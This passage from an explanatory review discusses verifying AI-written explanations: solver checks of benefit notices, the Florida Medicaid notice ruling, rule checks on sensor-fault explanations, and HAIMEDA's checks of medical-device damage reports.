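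Real faulty notices usually have the expected outcome and contain an error elsewhere. Suppose the San Diego man had earned only $1,000 and received the same notice. The formula for section 63-409.111 makes people above the income limit ineligible but implies nothing about anyone below it. The paper translates the county's reason into the same if-then formula, which does not state that this man's income is too high. The solver would find no conflict, since he could be ineligible on some other ground, and the system would accept a false notice.

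The paper uses the flipped copies only as test data, but they could provide a better check. The system could run both versions of every notice, which amounts to the entailment test used on contract clauses. With an income of $1,000, both versions would be consistent, showing that the stated reason does not support the decision.

Adding rules about who is eligible could also catch the false notice, but these rules are easy to get wrong. One of the thesis's reference translations makes everyone at or below the income limit eligible. The manual requires more than a low income, so this rule treats one requirement as if it were enough. A second translation makes anyone who is disabled or at least 60 eligible, and a third makes anyone who lives outside the county ineligible. A 70-year-old who applies in the wrong county is then both eligible and ineligible. The solver would reject any notice that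 triggered both rules, even an accurate one.

Sunny used these reference rules to mark the models' translations. With a template for the logical form, o1 succeeded in 27 to 29 of 30 attempts on each rule, compared with one to three with minimal instructions. But a translation that matched the reference rule on income would have been marked a success even though it misstated the law.

### What defective notices look like

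Defective notices are common enough to provide test cases. Federal rules require states to review a sample of SNAP refusals, terminations and suspensions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that in fiscal year 2023, reviewers found 17% of the decisions inaccurate, 18% of the notices inaccurate and 15% of the notices unclear or too vague. Some notices had both problems. States already judge the notice separately from the decision. An unclear notice counts as an error even if the refusal was correct, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*.

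A recent lawsuit over Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, describes such faults in detail. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Florida's notices ending people's coverage because of their income violated the US Constitution. An appeals court agreed in November, as Sexton (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court finds Florida’s Medicaid termination letters insufficient*. *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on behalf of the organisations that brought the case.

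Kimber Taylor, a mother, received a termination notice that gave no reason. A consistency test would not flag this notice, because it contains no explanation that could produce a contradiction. When she phoned, the state's call centre told her that she earned too much. But she had recently given birth, and she and her baby were entitled to coverage whatever her income. A system like the one for CalFresh could accept the call centre's explanation too, because it retrieves the rules that an explanation relies on, and this one relies only on the income limit.

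In another family, the state had apparently failed to count all the members of the household, which lowers the income limit. The solver could detect this error only if the case store had the correct household size. In the CalFresh experiment, the facts came from hearing decisions, which were written after the claimant had testified. A county that checked a notice before sending it would have only its own file, which could contain the same mistake as the notice.

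The judge also ordered Florida to include the household size, the income it had counted, the eligibility category and the income limit, so that people can check the decision. The San Diego reason, as the paper quotes it, gives neither the income nor the limit, yet it passes the solver's test because a vague reason can still be consistent with the law. The Florida ruling does not govern CalFresh, but Los Angeles County's social services department (DPSS) also lists "adequate computations" among the things a notice needs where they apply. California has told counties that the ready-made reasons in a drop-down menu are not detailed enough for notices about overpaid CalFresh benefits, according to LSNC's *Requiring use of the “Here’s Why” section of CalFresh overissuance notices*. Ordinary software could check for missing figures without a solver.

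California's hearings could supply notices for a harder test. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, the judge can rule that a notice was inadequate, and the county must then restore, while the case continues, any aid it had cut or ended. Running the system on these notices and on ones that judges found adequate would show how many real faults it misses and how many sound notices it rejects, which the flipped copies cannot measure.

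The checks would have to be scored against the ruling on the notice, because the result of the appeal can be misleading. The thesis treats a win for the applicant as a sign that the county's reasoning contradicted the law. But an applicant can win by producing a payslip the county had never seen, and a correct refusal can come with an incomprehensible letter.

### Legal validity and fidelity

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that it matters most whether the law supports a public agency's explanation, and less whether the explanation matches how a model works. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If a model ended someone's benefits because of their postcode, a surrogate that reported this would describe the model correctly but give a reason the law does not allow. A notice that cited the same person's excess income could be lawful but unrelated to what the model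 did.

Their argument has practical advantages. The county owes people a lawful reason whether a model, a rule engine or a caseworker made the decision, so one standard covers all three. Advocates and auditors can apply that standard without access to a software company's code. The standard also addresses whether the county is entitled to stop the payments, which is what the claimant most needs to know.

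Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes a similar case about credit scoring. He separates how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). In court, for example, a hunch may first lead a judge to a verdict, but an appeal examines the written reasons. Górski describes a technical explanation in which an age of 55 contributed 40% to a refusal. The applicant learns how the model behaved, but not whether the lender was allowed to consider age. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also favours legally valid justifications, partly because current methods of explaining models are unreliable.

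The thesis concedes that the system will pass a notice that gives an acceptable reason even if a hidden factor drove the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that people cannot genuinely contest a decision through an explanation that has no formal link to the reasoning behind it. The Florida case included a group of people in this position. *Chianne D Final Ruling* (2026) defines them as those whose notices gave no standard reason, or only reasons that did not identify income, although the state had relied on income. Someone in that group who was told she had failed to return a form could send it in and still lose her coverage because of her income.

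How serious this is depends on how much choice the law leaves to officials. SNAP is an entitlement, so everyone who qualifies must receive it. If a man's income is over the limit and no exception applies, the county has to end his benefits, whatever made it look at his file. A valid reason based on true facts is enough to show that the outcome was right. Such a reason is not enough where officials have discretion, for example over whom to investigate. An office could single out people of one nationality for review and find a lawful ground for termination in many of their files. Each notice would pass the check without revealing the discrimination.

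Using the check before sending a notice, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla suggest agencies do, could even make the real reason for a decision harder to find. If an office kept rewriting rejected notices until they passed, the notices would give lawful reasons that might have played no part in its decisions. Where a rule engine made the decision, the office could prevent this by comparing the notice with the engine's log of the rules it applied. Outsiders cannot do this for CalFresh because the internal workings of its eligibility decisions are not public.

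## Equipment faults and damage reports: checking the text a model writes

When a rule engine has decided a benefits case, an office can compare the notice with the engine's log. A program can make the same kind of comparison every time a language model puts a decision into words. This matters because the model's wording can differ from the decision, as it does in self-explanations and possibly in the model-written proof trees for medical diagnoses. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) tests such a program in industrial monitoring, where fixed detectors determine the cause of an unusual reading and a language model only explains the decision.

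### Three causes of a strange reading

Suppose the software that monitors a water tank receives an unexpected level reading. The water may have risen, the sensor may be failing, or a software fault may have changed the reading on its way from the sensor. Depending on the cause, the right response could be to adjust the pumps, repair the sensor or repair the connection.

Klymenko's *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) describes the detectors, which use classical statistics. Six identical readings in a row point to a stuck sensor. Four in a row that each repeat an earlier value exactly suggest that the software has resent old data. Another test uses the speed of a change. If σ is the sensor's normal noise, the simulated tank cannot rise or fall by more than 0.15σ per second. With an allowance for noise, the largest plausible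 change over five seconds is

$$5 \times 0.15\sigma + 2.4\sigma = 3.15\sigma$$

The detectors attribute a faster jump to the sensor. A fixed table determines which pattern takes priority, and the result is one of the three causes or "undetermined".

### Six rules for the explanation

The model receives the detectors' decision, the evidence for it, the sensor's range and normal noise, and the times of the first alarm and the decision. It also gets a list of eight follow-up checks, two for each possible result. It must return the cause, a short explanation and one of the checks. A program shows this reply to the operator only if it satisfies six rules:

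1. The reply has the required format.
2. The cause is the one the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation matches a number in the facts the model received, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause, judging by a list of phrases.
6. The explanation has at most 80 words.

For the third rule, a number x with d decimal places passes if the facts contain a number a such that

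$$|x - a| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}$$

If the only similar number in the facts is 7.43, the model may write 7.4 but not 7.5.

If the reply breaks a rule or the model does not respond, the operator sees a template instead. Software fills it with the cause, its meaning, the first two lines of evidence, the times and a suitable check. The template always satisfies the rules, so the operator never sees text that breaks them. When Klymenko simulated failures of the model's server, the template took at most 10.3 seconds to appear.

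### Results on 260 generated faults

The test used computer-generated readings from a tank and a heated vessel, with faults added at known times. Klymenko drew 260 incidents that the detectors had flagged, 20 for each of 13 types of fault. Four open-weight models explained every incident, and one did so twice, once in each of two software frameworks, giving 1,300 explanations in total. In a separate test, the models had to find the cause themselves, using either the detectors' evidence without the decision or the raw readings.

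| Model (parameters) | Explanations that quote a measurement | Median time | Right cause from evidence | Right cause from readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 14% | 0.2 s | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15% | 0.5 s | 59% | 38% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 45% | 0.6 s | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 65% | 14.7 s | 52% | 41% |

The detectors were right in 234 incidents, or 90%. The models did worst on corrupted data. The detectors identified all 100 of these cases, while the models identified only 20 to 57, even when given the evidence. Given only the readings, Llama and the smaller Qwen model named the sensor as the cause almost every time.

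This comparison favours the detectors. Klymenko designed both the detectors and the generated faults, and the sample excludes faults the detectors had missed. The models were given definitions of the causes but apparently not the table that turns evidence into a decision. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so a current one might do much better. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from real industrial sensors, the detectors detected 80.8% of them and gave the right cause for 84.5% of those.

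The models were much better at following the rules for explanations. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because Mistral left out a closing brace. The program therefore never had to correct an explanation's content in this test. It is still useful because the guarantee will hold if someone changes the model or the prompt.

The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of these repeated the wrong cause. A faithful explanation should do that, because a model that gave its own answer instead would hide the detectors' decision. Letting a model overrule the detectors would have done more harm than good. The smaller Qwen model found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents but gave a different answer from the detectors in 89 of the 234 they had got right.

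### Faithful but vague

To find errors that the rules miss, Klymenko rated a random sample of 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful. All four failures came from the smaller Qwen model, which had written 20 of the 50. Three described growing noise as a bias, which is a constant offset. A technician who believed this might recalibrate a sensor that needs replacing.

The count of 46 faithful explanations is generous because it includes ten in which Klymenko noted problems. Seven of these named one kind of data corruption where the evidence left three possibilities open, and one called an undetermined fault a sensor issue. The other two said that a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the time between the first alarm and the decision. They passed the third rule because the number 40 appears in the facts. Rejecting all ten would leave 36 faithful explanations. Klymenko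 built the system and was the only rater, so ratings by several operators would be more reliable.

An explanation can also be faithful because it is vague. Eight of Llama's ten explanations in the sample only restated the definition of the cause, which left little room for error but gave the operator no evidence to check. The template always includes lines of evidence, so an operator might learn more from it than from a small model's smoother prose. Klymenko suggests that a system could show the template immediately and replace it with a larger model's explanation when that is ready.

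### Checking a damage report against its sources

A sensor explanation has to match only one decision and a few numbers, but a report on a damaged medical device has many chapters based on an expert's notes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* by Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system from the University of Bamberg that helps a German expert witness write such reports for insurers, courts and public authorities. The case files are confidential, so the whole system runs on the expert's own computer. A small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on 899 earlier reports, writes the text.

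Before the model writes anything, rules check whether the notes contain enough information. For a description of the damage, the condition is

$$(T \land S \land C) \lor (C \land D \land P)$$

where T is the device type, S its serial number, C its category, D a description of the damage and P a party involved in the case. If the serial number is missing, the system can still proceed with the category, the description and the party. If neither combination is complete, it refuses to generate the text, because a model with too few details may invent them. Another rule applies when the notes contain a safety-critical term. The expert must then also supply the type of failure and the risk class.

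After the model writes a chapter, software extracts the dates, numbers and identifiers from both the notes and the chapter and compares them. An item found only in the chapter may be invented, and one found only in the notes may have been left out. The software treats "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date. But it flags differences that a human reader could easily miss, such as an identifier that ends in a zero in the notes (BF-1HTJ0) and in the letter O in the chapter (BF-1HTJO).

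Sentences are harder to compare because the model may legitimately rephrase them. The software combines five measures of how similar two sentences are in wording and meaning. At the default setting, a sentence counts as a match if its combined score is above 45% and the five measures agree closely enough. A false sentence can still score well because it may differ from the true one by a single word, as with "The pump fell before use" and "The pump fell after use". Who pays for the damage could depend on which of these is true.

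According to the master's thesis behind the system, *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch, 2025), the software shows the expert possible errors in red, with suggested replacements, and items it has already replaced in violet.

### How many errors the checks find

Sigloch and Benzmüller took statements from real reports, planted errors in some and removed important information from others. They ran each check 100 times.

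| What the software checks | False content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Required information in the notes | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Short phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

According to the abstract, the software detects "over 83%" of false structured items, such as dates and identifiers. The comparison is exact, but the software can only compare items that it recognises. It does not extract a serial number, for example, if no pattern covers the number's format. Sigloch therefore expects the detection rate to rise as programmers add patterns.

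The test also included correct statements, but the paper doesn't report how often the software wrongly flagged them. This matters because every false alarm takes up the expert's time. The expert rated the detection of structured items 4.5 out of 5 and the checking of full statements only 2.5.

The reported 30% time saving comes from six reports by this one expert, three written with HAIMEDA and three without. The average time per report fell from ten hours to seven. Writing took three hours instead of six and research took two instead of three, but the final review took two hours instead of one. These figures exclude site inspections, calls to the parties and 2.25 hours of initial training. The reports were similar in scope but covered different cases, which may explain some of the difference. The expert had also helped to define what the system should do.

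The longer review is probably necessary, since the software misses more than a quarter of false statements. The study did not measure how many errors remained in the finished reports, so it cannot show whether the faster reports were as accurate as the others.

### An accurate text that misleads

The rate for missing statements, 65%, is the lowest in the table. When the model leaves something out, there is no sentence to check, so the software has to infer the omission from the lack of a good match. HAIMEDA does look for omissions, whereas none of Klymenko's six rules requires the explanation to include any particular evidence or warning.

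One of the larger Qwen model's explanations states that a vessel's temperature changed by 4.23σ at a plausible rate, "indicating a genuine process change". It passed all six rules. Now suppose that the temperature never changed and the sensor was slowly drifting. With x as the true temperature, b as the sensor's bias, n as noise and β as the change per second, the two possibilities give

$$(x_t + \beta t) + b_t + n_t = x_t + (b_t + \beta t) + n_t$$

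The left side shows a real change in temperature and the right side shows a drifting sensor. The readings are identical, so analysing this sensor alone cannot distinguish them unless the drift is faster than the vessel could heat or cool. The detectors usually classify such a change as real once it has levelled off. Klymenko found that, in the full benchmark, the detectors attributed 176 of 207 sensor drifts to a real change and only 2 to the sensor. About a quarter of their "real change" decisions were wrong, and drift caused nearly all of these errors.

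An operator who reads Qwen's sentence would not know this. The sentence gives the right number and matches the detectors' cause and reasoning, but the operator might turn down the heating of a vessel that was at the correct temperature. The fifth rule could make the problem worse. It allows an explanation to mention competing causes when the decision is "undetermined", but if the decision is "real change", the program might reject a sentence that warns of a drifting sensor.

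Engineers know in advance which decisions have this weakness, so they could add a fixed warning to every "real change" decision based on a single sensor, and a program could easily check for it. A better remedy is to add a second instrument that measures the rate of change directly. With this instrument, the detectors correctly identified 93% of the drifts they noticed.

### Looking for what is missing

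In longer texts, nobody can list every necessary warning in advance, and asking another language model to look for gaps works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and tested whether a model scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Across eight ways of asking, the model succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

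The models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient and then looked for each one in the note. The version that found the most omissions still detected only 36.9% of the incomplete notes, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This method also wouldn't find the missing warning about drift, because the facts that Klymenko's system gives the model do not appear to include one.

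A list of facts also doesn't show which ones matter, and a good summary omits most of its source. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records clinicians would cover in their own summaries. The system picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether a new summary covers them. For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed the ten most important gaps found by this system and ten found by a system that used a language model to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 gaps per summary from the trained system and 3.3 from the other.

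HAIMEDA's 899 earlier reports could serve the same purpose if the expert has kept the notes behind them. A model trained this way would also learn the expert's habits, so it would probably not flag a fact the expert regularly leaves out.
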